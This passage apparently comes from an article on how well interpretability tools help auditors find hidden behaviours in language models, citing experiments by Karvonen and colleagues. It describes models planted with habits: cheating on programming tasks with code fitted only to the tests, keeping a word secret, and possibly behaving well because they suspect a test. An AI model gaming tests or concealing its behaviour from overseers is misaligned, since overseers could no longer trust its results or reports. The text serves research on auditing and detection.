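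A sparse autoencoder could still help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 audits by conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to regulation and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It did better still with an activation oracle (14 of 16) and with a tool for starting the model's answers (15 of 16).

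In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder found a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent didn't use it to form the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and code instead.

### Habits that nobody planted

Planted habits may also be unusually easy to find, because the training that plants them can leave traces unrelated to the text the model is reading. For example, one group of models had learned to keep a certain word secret. An auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active at the start of the answer but absent from the conversation.

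Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that arose without such training. When they showed Gemma-3-27B a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of numbers the function returned in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it. They found thousands of such cases with an automated process that changed prompts and measured how often the behaviour occurred.

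Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether explanations help to predict the effect of such a change. The predictor, a language model, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. The predictor could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

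None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model, with predictors from any of the three companies. More elaborate instructions for using the tools made no difference. All four authors had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had a reason to give the tools a fair chance.

The tools' output sometimes helped the predictor and sometimes misled it. It usually referred to both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but didn't connect them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A description of the activations for the randomNum prompt might include both "maximum and minimum" and "a range of numbers", but the predictor could have learned that much from the prompt.

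Some researchers argue that such tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. However, the sample is small, and a cause can be easier to guess once someone knows it exists and has described the behaviour clearly.

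The experiment didn't allow the predictor to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the test it was supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against activation patching and other interventions. They also can't show how well a perfect tool would do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the test. A person can check for the randomNum error by renaming the parameters and counting the mistakes, but no equally simple edit shows whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.
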